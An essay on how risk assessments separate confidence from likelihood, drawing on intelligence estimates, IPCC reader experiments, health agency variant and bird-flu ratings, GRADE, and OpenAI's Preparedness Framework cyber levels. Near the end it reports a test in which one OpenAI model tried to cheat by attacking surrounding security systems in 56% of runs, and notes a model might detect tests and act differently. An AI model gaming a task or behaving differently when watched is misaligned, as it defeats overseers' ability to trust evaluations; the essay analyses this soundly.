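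The review found that the evidence did not justify high confidence in the "aspired" judgement. It also criticised the rushed timetable and the close involvement of the agencies' heads. Two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had argued at the time for leaving the judgement out, because they thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary to the paper. But the reviewers did not dispute the credibility of the secret report that was the main basis for the judgement.

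John Brennan and James Clapper, who led the CIA and ODNI in 2017, defended the assessment in the *New York Times* later that month. They argued that several long investigations had already confirmed its findings and the rigour of its analysis.

Both sides had political reasons to care about the result, but their dispute over the rating is also a disagreement about method. Someone who agrees with Friedman and Zeckhauser that one decisive source can be enough could accept "high" based on one excellent report, while someone who thinks high confidence requires corroboration from several sources would choose "moderate" given the same report. Directive 203 doesn't define the levels, so it can't be used to decide which rating is correct.

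### Does stated confidence predict accuracy?

Very little published evidence shows whether assessors use the scales consistently. According to the history that ODNI released, repeated revisions of the guidance had failed to show that confidence levels give accurate insight into uncertainty. Marcoci and colleagues found little research even on the broader question of whether following the directive's standards makes analysts more accurate, and they did not test it themselves. They mention another scholar's remark that a few studies had linked good analytic practice to accuracy, but they had not been able to see those studies.

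Single cases don't help much in judging whether assessors use the scales consistently. One failure, such as the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, can't show how often high-confidence judgements are wrong. Judgements about the origin of COVID-19 can't yet be checked, because the origin is still unsettled.

Researchers can also easily test the wrong thing by judging confidence levels on whether forecasts come true. Suppose they collect 200 forecasts that analysts called "likely", half with high confidence and half with low. Since "likely" means 55–80%, between 55 and 80 of each hundred should come true. If about 70 did in both groups, the analysts would have used the likelihood scale well, and the confidence levels would have made no difference to accuracy. The confidence levels could still be useful if they showed which estimates would probably change when new information arrived.

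A better test would follow the estimates over time. If confidence reflects the strength of the evidence, analysts should usually revise their low-confidence estimates more than their high-confidence ones, provided that new evidence is equally available for both. Researchers could test IPCC findings the same way, by checking whether later reports overturn medium-confidence findings more often than high-confidence ones.

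Judgements that come with a confidence level but no probability, such as the claims that Iran had halted its weapons programme and that Putin wanted to help Trump, need a different test. Readers will reasonably take "high confidence" in such a claim to mean that it is very probably true, so claims marked "high" should turn out true more often than those marked "moderate". Checking this would require a large set of such claims whose truth is now known, including those that are still secret.

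## Do readers keep the two apart?

Readers may misunderstand confidence and likelihood even when assessors follow every rule for using them. Psychologists have repeatedly tested how people interpret probability words, with thousands of participants in many countries, but they know much less about how people interpret confidence levels.

### Turning words back into numbers

The best-known experiments use the IPCC's own sentences. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the 2007 assessment. For each sentence, they used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

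One group saw only the sentences. Another group also saw the IPCC's table of words and probabilities, and could bring it back at any time by clicking a button. The remaining participants saw a range printed beside the word in every sentence, as in "very likely (above 90%)". Here are the median estimates, with the two groups that saw no range in the text combined:

| Term | IPCC meaning | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
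|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical estimate for "very unlikely" was no lower than for "unlikely". The table barely helped with this term, as about half the people in each group (52% with the table and 51% without) thought "very unlikely" meant a range entirely above 10%.

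Printing the range in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%, which is still high given that readers could see the range on the screen.

Some of those errors probably came from the wording of the sentences. The researchers wanted three examples of each main term, so they rewrote four of the IPCC's statements. In one of the new versions, it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the negatives, or who expected more heat waves, would have chosen a high number. But this can't explain the results for "very likely". A quarter of participants put that term below 70% in a straightforward sentence about past temperatures, and Budescu and colleagues doubted that the scientists had meant anything so low.

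Budescu's team found the same pattern outside Illinois, first in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans and then in a much larger survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in all 25 samples of the larger survey read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public gave "very unlikely" an average value of 41%. Printing the numerical ranges helped in every language and made readings more similar across languages.

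Arithmetic may partly explain why people drift towards 50%, since someone who misjudges a 95% chance has far more room to go too low than too high. People may also be mixing in their own doubts. The researchers asked what the authors meant, but a reader who only half trusts climate scientists may find it hard to answer "95%" on their behalf. This explanation fits the American survey of 2012, in which readings varied with people's politics and their views on climate change. However, the 2009 experiment had shown no consistent pattern of that kind. If the explanation is right, some readers combine likelihood with their own confidence in the source before anyone shows them a confidence level.

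Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead changed the definitions to suit the readers. They set new ranges for four of the terms based on Americans' accounts of what the terms meant in daily life, then checked these ranges against Australian and British participants' answers for the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

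Some of that gain is automatic, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and any wider range would include more answers. A wider range is also less informative. If "very likely" started at 80%, a government couldn't tell from the word alone that scientists had put the chance above 90%. Budescu's solution is to always print a range and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example "likely (65–75%)".

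### When the outcome is severe

Harris and Corner (2011) found that people give the same probability word a higher number when it describes a severe outcome than when it describes a more neutral one. For instance, a reader might take "unlikely" to mean 15% for a stained shirt and 25% for a poisoned well.

Budescu and colleagues cite 2003 work by Patt and Schrag, who reported that people who use probability words interpret them differently from people who hear them, and that interpretations vary with the severity of the event. The Illinois volunteers also gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about extreme temperatures than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues attributed the difference to the vagueness of "most extreme", but acknowledged that severity could also have affected the answers.

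Severity matters for any scale of danger, including those AI developers use, because nearly everything on such a scale is severe. Readers already tend to take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than intended, and a frightening outcome would raise their estimate further. They tend to read "likely" as too low, so the two errors may partly cancel out there, though nobody should rely on that. A company that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" would do better to print the number as well.

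### How "unlikely" affects trust in the evidence

A probability word can also change what readers think of the evidence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants.

In one of the experiments, 481 people in the UK gave similar probabilities to "unlikely" (24% on average) and "a small possibility" (19%). They then imagined scientists discussing a forecast. When a scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought that scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility".

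This is a natural way to read "unlikely", because people often say "that's unlikely" in reply to someone who has just claimed that something is likely. "Unlikely" also makes people think of reasons something won't happen, while "a small possibility" makes them think of reasons it might.

The effect also appeared without an imagined argument, in another experiment where 414 people read newspaper headlines about future warming in Australia and falling rainfall in Africa. When the headline used "unlikely", they thought fewer climate scientists would agree with the forecast, and the difference was large for warming but small for rainfall. They also thought the evidence for the warming forecast was weaker, but their ratings of the rainfall evidence didn't clearly differ.

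Readers in these experiments saw no confidence level, so they apparently judged evidence and agreement, the two components of IPCC confidence, from the probability word alone. The word "unlikely" might have the same effect in a finding marked "unlikely (*high confidence*)" and undermine the stated confidence. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases instead of ones like "unlikely". A numerical range of 10–33% also gave readers a stronger impression of agreement than "unlikely" did.

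The question about agreement may have caused some of this. A participant who reads that a 3°C rise is unlikely, and is then asked how many scientists would agree, might answer how many expect a 3°C rise. That number would be low even if the participant understood the forecast. Participants could also have misread the question about evidence, taking "how solid is the evidence" to mean the evidence for the rise.

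### Confidence in full sentences

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three components of confidence on people who might have to act on an intelligence report: 223 students at the National War College, which trains mid-career military officers and civilian officials. Each student read about three decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

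In the rescue case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were inside a compound at either 60% or 75%. The next sentence gave the three components of confidence. The analysts had either little reliable evidence or a lot, they disagreed either significantly or hardly at all, and they thought further investigation either could change their estimate substantially or would not. The researchers chose each version at random. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that leaders should approve the raid, that leaders should gather more information first, that acting would be ethically problematic, and that acting would be hard to defend to the public.

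The students supported action more when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed and when further work was unlikely to change the estimate. Reliable evidence also seemed to increase support, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The reliability of the evidence had its greatest effect on whether the students thought the decision would be hard to defend in public.

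The answers about waiting are the most interesting. These are the average ratings for gathering more information first:

| | More work could change the estimate | More work would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts disagree** | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| **Analysts mostly agree** | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Students wanted to wait when more work could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. They became more willing to act when more work wouldn't change it, but the increase was much smaller if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this is a sensible way to combine the two pieces of information. Alternatively, the students may not have quite believed analysts who disagreed with one another yet claimed further work would be pointless.

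This is good evidence that professionals can use information about confidence when someone spells it out. It doesn't show that they would get the same information from a label such as "low confidence".

Friedman and Zeckhauser also asked 1,000 people recruited online to act as analysts. Each answered ten questions about politics, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, then rated the three components on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. On the Clinton question, they tended to think that they had plenty of reliable evidence and that more study wouldn't change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. A single confidence level would have left out part of that answer. These people had no training in the distinction, so the public can probably grasp it when asked about each part separately.

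### Confidence as a label

Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, came closer to testing the labels that agencies actually use. Her participants read about three overseas military operations, turned the analysts' judgements into numbers and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. The first two experiments, with 275 and 796 people, compared four formats:

- the probability and confidence phrases in the text, with no further help
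- the same phrases with a table of probability ranges
- the phrases with a table whose ranges varied with the level of confidence
- a probability phrase in the text followed by a range that varied in the same way

The tables and printed ranges helped people read the probability phrases, as they had in Budescu's experiments, but did not help them read confidence. Participants' own intervals and decisions did not reflect the stated confidence as they should have.

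This will disappoint anyone who hoped to express confidence through the width of a range. The Illinois experiment had made that look promising. Some of its volunteers saw ranges only five or ten percentage points wide, and their own intervals for "very likely" were about half as wide as those of people who saw the IPCC's ranges. But these volunteers were asked what range the authors meant just after reading a narrow one, so they could have copied it without thinking about the strength of the evidence.

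In Duke's third experiment, with 510 people, participants' approval of the operations corresponded better to the stated level of confidence when they also learned where the analysts' uncertainty came from. This supports the US directive's requirement that analysts explain the basis of their uncertainty. But it is only one result, from an experiment about military operations, and it may not hold for climate reports or safety assessments.

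These studies leave two practical questions open. One is whether readers treat low confidence as low probability. The War College students were less willing to act when the analysts disagreed, but Friedman and Zeckhauser did not ask them to estimate the probability themselves. A student who opposed the hostage rescue may have accepted the 75% chance and wanted a firmer basis for risking soldiers' lives, or may have privately reduced it to 60%. Duke did ask for numbers, and found that people failed to adjust the precision of their estimates for confidence. That is a different mistake from lowering the estimate itself. (IPCC authors in Kause's survey did widen their ranges when confidence was lower, but they know the system far better than most readers.)

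US analysts must put confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. The hostage case followed that rule and the students coped well, but the experiment can't show that the layout made any difference, because no comparison group read both judgements in one sentence.

### Abbottabad: a range becomes an even chance

Before the Abbottabad raid, President Obama also heard estimates lower than the two CIA officials' 95% and 60%, some as low as 30% or 40%, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. He reportedly told his advisers that the odds came down to 50–50.

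If the lowest estimate is taken as 35%, the three estimates average about 63%, not 50%. Obama might have had good reasons to go lower, for example that the officials who had spent years on the hunt wanted it to succeed. But if he chose 50% because his advisers disagreed, he treated doubt about the estimate as a reason to lower it.

If the advisers' figures had run from 5% to 40%, a president who treats any serious disagreement as a coin toss would have raised the odds to 50% rather than lowered them.

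In this case the mistake, if it was one, did no harm. Obama was willing to order the raid at 50%, so he would presumably have ordered it at 63%. It would have mattered if he had thought the raid was worth the risk to the soldiers only at a probability above, say, 55%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure. Obama's advisers could have given him one figure for the immediate decision, and told him separately why they disagreed and whether waiting would help.

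### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites in Iran, and President Trump announced that they had been obliterated. Within days, journalists obtained the conclusions of a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment. The agency's analysts judged, with low confidence, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months.

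Many news reports led with the "few months" estimate and presented it as evidence against Trump's claim. Officials instead emphasised the low-confidence label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited it as a reason to dismiss the assessment, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said newer intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair.

Low confidence in the "few months" estimate meant that it could easily change, which was a good reason to wait for better information. But the low confidence did not support the claim that the sites had been destroyed. Working from a few days of fragmentary evidence, the analysts could have underestimated or overestimated the damage. Hegseth treated the label almost as if it meant "probably false", and anyone who read only a headline about the "few months" would not have seen the label.

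A clearer label might not have prevented this, since both sides had strong reasons to prefer their own reading. Hegseth told reporters that the assessment mentioned gaps in the information and relied on key assumptions, as it acknowledged. Those details would have helped a neutral reader see what the analysts didn't know, but the public heard them as part of an argument for ignoring the estimate.

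## Which risk scales already print a confidence rating beside the level?

Several public bodies, most of them in health, already publish a confidence rating beside the risk level. Early in an outbreak, officials still have little data but have to publish a risk level that other people will act on.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the simplest layout. Its *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2024) opens with a two-entry table that lists overall global risk as "High" and confidence in the available information as "Moderate". The two scales use the same words, so a hurried reader could mistake both ratings for grades of risk.

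WHO headquarters led that assessment and rated its confidence in the information. In its manual for rapid assessments, WHO (2012) instead asks teams to state their confidence in the assessment itself. The two ratings can differ. If reports from six countries are all patchy but all describe full hospitals, a team may distrust the figures and still be sure that the risk is high.

### Bird flu in the United States

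The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives more detail. In CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), its experts assessed H5N1 bird flu, which had spread through poultry and dairy cows. These were the ratings on 28 February 2025:

| | Likelihood of infection | Impact | Risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Very low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
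| People in contact with animals that may be infected | Low to high | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate |

CDC's table shows likelihood, impact and confidence as well as the risk level. CDC's experts derive the risk level from likelihood and impact alone. They rate confidence by the quality and extent of the evidence and by how well different pieces of it support each other. Doubts about the evidence therefore have no formal effect on the risk level, but they could still influence it, because CDC says its teams choose the levels subjectively.

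*CDC A(H5N1) Bird Flu Response Update March 19* (2025) defines "moderate confidence" as meaning that the information is credible and plausible but the analysis involves some gaps or assumptions. This is close to the National Intelligence Council's definition.

CDC also gave its reasons: testing varied between places and kinds of animal, nobody knew how many wild birds carried the virus, and it was unclear whether the route of infection affected how ill people became. It separately listed what could change the assessment, such as spread between people outside a household or sustained spread among pigs. That list is probably more useful to a hospital manager than the word "moderate".

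Both groups received the same confidence rating for almost the same reasons. A year later, CORI's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also gave a confidence rating of "moderate". It cited testing of milk and wastewater as support for the rating, and gaps in human testing and possible underreporting among farm workers as weaknesses. Assessors may pick "moderate" by default, as intelligence analysts seem to, but three organisations choosing it doesn't prove this.

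### A rule for setting confidence

The UK Health Security Agency's *Influenza A(H5N1) 2.3.4.4b B3.13* (2024) used a more mechanical method for the same virus, placing the American cattle outbreak on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 3 means limited spread among mammals, or spread that depends on conditions such as intensive farming. Level 4 includes sustained outbreaks in mammals and limited spread between people.

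The assessors then counted how many of three kinds of evidence supported a level: the pattern of cases, the virus's genes and laboratory experiments. One kind meant low confidence, two moderate and three high. All three fitted level 3, but the pattern of cases also fitted level 4. UKHSA therefore reported level 3 with high confidence and added, with low confidence, that the outbreak might have risen to level 4. A group of government and university specialists made the assessment, and NERVTAG, a committee that advises the government on respiratory viruses, ratified it.

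This is the kind of repeatable rule that Janzwood wanted IPCC teams to write down. Giving two levels with different confidence also resembles the nested ranges described earlier, and it shows which way the assessors think they might be wrong. But under this rule, assessors count the kinds of evidence without weighing them. If a new strain were plainly spreading from patient to patient through a hospital before any laboratory had studied it, they could have only low confidence that it was spreading between people.

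The same document contains forecasts, for which UKHSA defined confidence differently. It gave UK cattle a 10–20% chance of catching this strain within six months, with moderate confidence. The chance that the virus would evolve to spread between people had been 0–5% before the outbreak. The assessors agreed that it had risen, but couldn't say whether it was now 10–20% or 25–35%, and reported low confidence. In these forecasts, "low" meant that critical uncertainties could invalidate the judgement, whereas a few pages earlier it meant that only one kind of evidence supported the level.

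### The Delta variant, edition by edition

Public Health England, UKHSA's predecessor, rated coronavirus variants in 2021 on how easily they spread, how ill they made people, and how well they evaded immunity from past infection or vaccines. It gave each indicator a colour and a separate confidence level, with a paragraph of explanation instead of an overall colour.

Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) defined high confidence as good evidence from several reliable sources, agreement among experts and experience of similar incidents. Moderate confidence required adequate evidence, and the opinion of two trusted experts could be enough. Low confidence covered poor evidence, disagreement among experts and a lack of experience.

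Delta was spreading in Britain that spring alongside Alpha, the variant that already dominated there. The assessments began with Public Health England's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021), published on 7 May, and continued in a series of one-page updates. Here are four of the editions, with confidence in brackets:

| Indicator | 7 May | 21 May | 3 June | 23 July |
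|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Faster than the original virus (moderate) | Faster than the original virus (high) | Faster than the original virus (high) | Faster than the original virus (high) |
| Severity | Not rated | Not rated | Higher risk of hospital admission than Alpha (low) | Higher risk of hospital admission than Alpha (low) |
| Immunity from past infection | Laboratory evidence of evasion (low) | Laboratory evidence of evasion (low) | Laboratory evidence of evasion (low) | More reinfections (low) |
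| Vaccines | Laboratory evidence of evasion (low) | Less protection (moderate after one dose, low after two) | Less protection (high) | Less protection (high) |

Public Health England's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) raised its confidence in the finding on spread from moderate to high between 7 and 21 May. The finding was already at the top of the scale on 7 May and stayed there, so a colour alone would have shown no change.

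It would also have left out the most important comparison at the time, which was with Alpha. On 7 May the scientists judged Delta at least as transmissible as Alpha. They called it "likely" to be more transmissible on 21 May and "highly likely" on 3 June. The change to "highly likely" affected neither the colour nor the confidence level, because the headline still compared Delta with the original virus from 2020. Readers had to look in the small print for the likelihood, a third judgement separate from the colour and the confidence level.

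For vaccines, both the finding and the confidence in it changed. By 21 May, evidence from vaccinated people as well as laboratories suggested that one dose gave about 20 percentage points less protection against symptoms from Delta than from Alpha. The possible reduction after two doses was small and was rated low confidence. The NHS's *Public health leaders urge caution in areas of high Covid-19 variant prevalence* reports that confidence in this reduction had reached moderate by 27 May. On 3 June, 13 days after the first rating, the finding had not been overturned and Public Health England gave all of it high confidence, with English and Scottish data now agreeing.

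The scientists were highly confident that protection had fallen, but very uncertain how much protection two doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine had lost. Someone who saw "HIGH" in the vaccine row might have taken it to mean that the vaccines were failing badly.

The entry for past infection changed in the opposite way. On 23 July, Public Health England reported an early signal of extra reinfections in national data, but left its confidence at low. The colour went from amber to red, according to the Welsh Government's *Technical Advisory Cell* (2021). People who saw only the colour could have thought this red was as well supported as the finding on vaccines.

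On 10 June, Public Health England was still analysing whether vaccines kept people infected with Delta out of hospital. By 25 June, it judged that they did. This was good news for people with two doses, but all four confidence levels stayed the same because the scale had no separate entry for vaccine protection against severe illness.

If Public Health England had given Delta only the colour of its worst indicator, that rating would have been at the top of the scale from 7 May onwards and would have hidden every change in the table.

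UKHSA used much the same system for later variants. In November 2021, its *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) rated the transmissibility of AY.4.2, a slowly spreading relative of Delta, red with low confidence. A month later, UKHSA also rated the growth of Omicron red, but with high confidence.

The Omicron assessment also rated confidence in an effect separately from confidence in its causes, as the IPCC guidance recommends. UKHSA was highly confident that Omicron was outgrowing Delta but unsure why. It had moderate confidence that Omicron evaded immunity and low confidence that it was inherently at least as transmissible as Delta. UKHSA gave severity no colour because there weren't enough data. This was better than choosing amber, which would have looked like a finding of medium severity.

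### Whether confidence changes the response

Public Health England's framework didn't tie any action to its colours or confidence levels. The agency made Delta a "variant of concern" on 6 May 2021, when it had only moderate confidence in the finding on spread and no rating for severity. So it acted before it had high confidence, but it had no published rule that moderate confidence was enough.

The rating reached some decision-makers. On 23 July, advisers told Welsh ministers that the reinfection entry had turned red, but with low confidence because the numbers were small. Their summary doesn't show whether the ministers would have acted differently without that caveat. SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, received the 3 June edition for its meeting that day. According to Public Health England's *Investigation of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (2021), participants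 could read it but did not discuss it.

The American and WHO assessments also seem to inform decisions without prescribing them. CDC's *CFA's Outbreak Response Work* describes how the American assessments inform the agency's leaders and public health professionals. WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* explains that the method shapes the organisation's advice, and assessors following WHO's manual recommend actions and state their level of confidence. But none of these bodies appears to have a rule that low confidence automatically strengthens or weakens the response.

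WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* links the level of risk to a set of immediate measures. It is for officials who need to act quickly, sometimes before they have fully verified an event. WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026) is mainly for serious events that have no predetermined response. Officials using that tool have more room to consider doubts about the evidence because they still have to decide what to do.

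Avalanche forecasts are aimed at people who decide for themselves. Avalanche Canada's forecasters rate the danger on a five-step scale from low to extreme, and publish a confidence level with a short explanation. The standard travel advice goes with the danger level, so low confidence doesn't change it, but skiers can use the explanation. If forecasters are unsure how much snow a storm will bring, a skier can check the depth of new snow in the morning and turn back if there is more than expected. If forecasters are unsure about a weak layer deep in the snow, which a skier can't easily check, the skier might choose a gentler slope.

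### Medicine: certainty as part of the recommendation

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate how certain the evidence is separately from how well the treatment works, and use both to decide what to recommend.

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how assessors rate evidence. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and that from observational studies, in which researchers don't choose who gets the treatment, starts at "low". Assessors lower the rating for problems such as badly run studies, inconsistent results, sparse data or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it if larger doses have larger effects, or if the effect is very strong.

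Suppose several trials find that a pill cuts the risk of a stroke from 4% to 3%. The evidence starts with a rating of "high". If the trials have serious flaws, the rating drops to "moderate", and if their results also conflict, it drops to "low". The estimate is still a fall of one percentage point, but doctors now have less reason to rely on it. Another pill that seemed to cut the risk from 4% to 1% could have the same low rating.

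GRADE rates certainty and effect size separately, but a large effect can raise the certainty rating. If an observational study finds slightly fewer deaths among treated patients, they may have been healthier to begin with. That explanation is much less plausible if the treated patients died a tenth as often. A very large effect can raise observational evidence by two grades, from "low" to "high", provided nothing else casts serious doubt on the result.

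The meaning of the certainty grades is less clear. The table in *Scandinavian guidelines for initial management of minimal, mild and moderate head injuries* defines "moderate" as both confidence that the estimate is close to the truth and an expectation that further research may change it. The one label therefore covers two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's components, reliability and responsiveness.

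Guideline writers then make a strong or weak recommendation, based on the certainty of the evidence, the benefits, harms and costs, and what patients are likely to want. Low certainty usually makes a recommendation weaker, but its effect depends on the case. It is a good reason to hold back a drug with serious side effects for a mild rash, but a poor reason to withhold a cheap and fairly safe drug from someone who will otherwise probably die. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, asks its committees to use their judgement rather than a formula to decide what the evidence means, after others have assessed its quality.

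### Do the ratings help?

WHO, CDC, the UK agencies and Avalanche Canada don't appear to have published any test of whether their confidence ratings help people make better decisions. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the Delta assessments to two groups of hospital managers, one with the confidence column and one without, then compare what each group prepared for and how it changed its plans after the next edition came out.

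In two small trials published in 2010, Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman found that readers understood a medical review better when it included a summary table with GRADE ratings. The table also set out the main results conveniently, so the improvement may have had little to do with the ratings.

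## What do AI risk levels now say about how sure the assessors are?

Unlike the health agencies, AI developers don't print a confidence rating beside their risk levels. They often explain in the text how sure they are. But a company can raise a level because its model has become more capable or because the company has become less certain what the model can do, and the label is the same in both cases.

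### How a model gets its level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The levels apply separately to cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. For each level in each area, OpenAI describes a capability threshold, the ability that would put a model at that level.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that a model has High cyber capability if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into the systems of companies or industrial sites. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack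 on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

Staff then test the model on sets of standard problems, and specialists check what attacks they can get it to produce. No test measures the threshold directly, so people have to judge whether the results show the ability it describes. If they think so, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse and guarding the model more closely against theft.

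The level describes what the model can do, not how likely harm is. A model can stay at Critical while better safeguards make harm less likely. The probability most relevant to the level is the chance that the model has the ability.

Suppose a company thinks safeguards are justified whenever the chance that a model meets the threshold is above 5%. It would give the same label to a model with a 6% chance and a model with a 99% chance. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but an outsider learns from the label only that the chance is above 5%, and only if the company has published its cut-off.

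### "High" without definitive evidence

OpenAI first used a precautionary "High" in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway. An employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said that the company couldn't "say for sure" but that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible.

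The new label did not necessarily reflect a jump in ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch's independent review of the system card, found that the model did about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have worried about what the agent could do with its tools outside the tests, and the label doesn't show which.

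In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. It also praised the detail in the system card, whose readers knew that "High" was a precaution.

OpenAI explained again in August 2025 that it was treating GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. By February 2026, in the introduction to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models". A new reader couldn't tell from this whether the company had since found firmer evidence or was just continuing the precaution.

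The same card contains a fresh precaution, this time for cybersecurity. Here is how OpenAI's wording on cyber capability changed over ten months:

| Date | Model | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Does not reach High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Does not reach High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, because OpenAI cannot rule it out |
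| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "May meet" Critical, on preliminary evidence |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI believes that it meets Critical |

The judgements in the first two rows were probably less certain than they sound. OpenAI added in November that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future, and in December it was planning as though each new model could reach it. Yet that same month it said flatly that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability". If doubt is enough for a "High" rating, "does not reach High" should mean that OpenAI has ruled out High capability. The wording is consistent with that, but also with a model that OpenAI thought would probably fall just short.

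For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence and was taking a precaution. Within a day, Fortune (2026) reported the precautionary approach, but also a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune described it as the first model that OpenAI *believes* is good enough to enable real harm, although the precaution meant only that OpenAI couldn't rule this out.

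"Cannot rule out" is a poor guide to probability because it meant different things in the Iran estimate and the IPCC's sea level finding. OpenAI uses it for a possibility serious enough to need safeguards, whose chance could be small or large. When a company has a strong reason to be cautious, readers learn more from the phrase about the company's caution than about the model.

### Astra: from doubt to belief in 25 days

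On 7 August 2026, OpenAI based its statement about Astra on expert assessments and on internal tests from "the past few days". It had reached its conclusion the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gives much more specific evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its attacks used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

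Specialists also had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web page, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in skilled hands. It is less clear that Astra meets the definition of Critical, which requires attacks on "many" hardened systems "without human intervention". OpenAI describes two such systems, and calls the work on them "expert-led" without explaining how much the experts steered it. The company may have tested more systems than it described, or it may have judged that a model with these abilities could probably meet the full definition. Readers could tell which if OpenAI had said how sure it was, and why.

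OpenAI wrote instead that "we now believe" Astra meets the threshold. On Sherman Kent's chart of odds, "we believe" would mean a probability of about 75%. OpenAI probably meant something stronger, but it doesn't say.

The risk level had little to do with when OpenAI acted. On 7 August, while still unsure of the danger, it tightened security and paused some internal work on Astra. By 1 September it was surer of the danger but also closer to release, because it thought the safeguards had improved. Someone following only the level would have seen it rise to Critical as the company prepared to sell the model.

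OpenAI also gives no confidence rating for its separate judgement that the safeguards are good enough. One piece of evidence for that judgement is a test in which a model could either solve a very hard problem or cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of runs, which determines how much a count of zero shows. If Astra made no attempts in 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% interval), compared with 0.3% if it made none in 1,000. Neither interval allows for the chance that Astra detected the test and would behave differently elsewhere.

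### Anthropic and the thresholds it no longer has to settle

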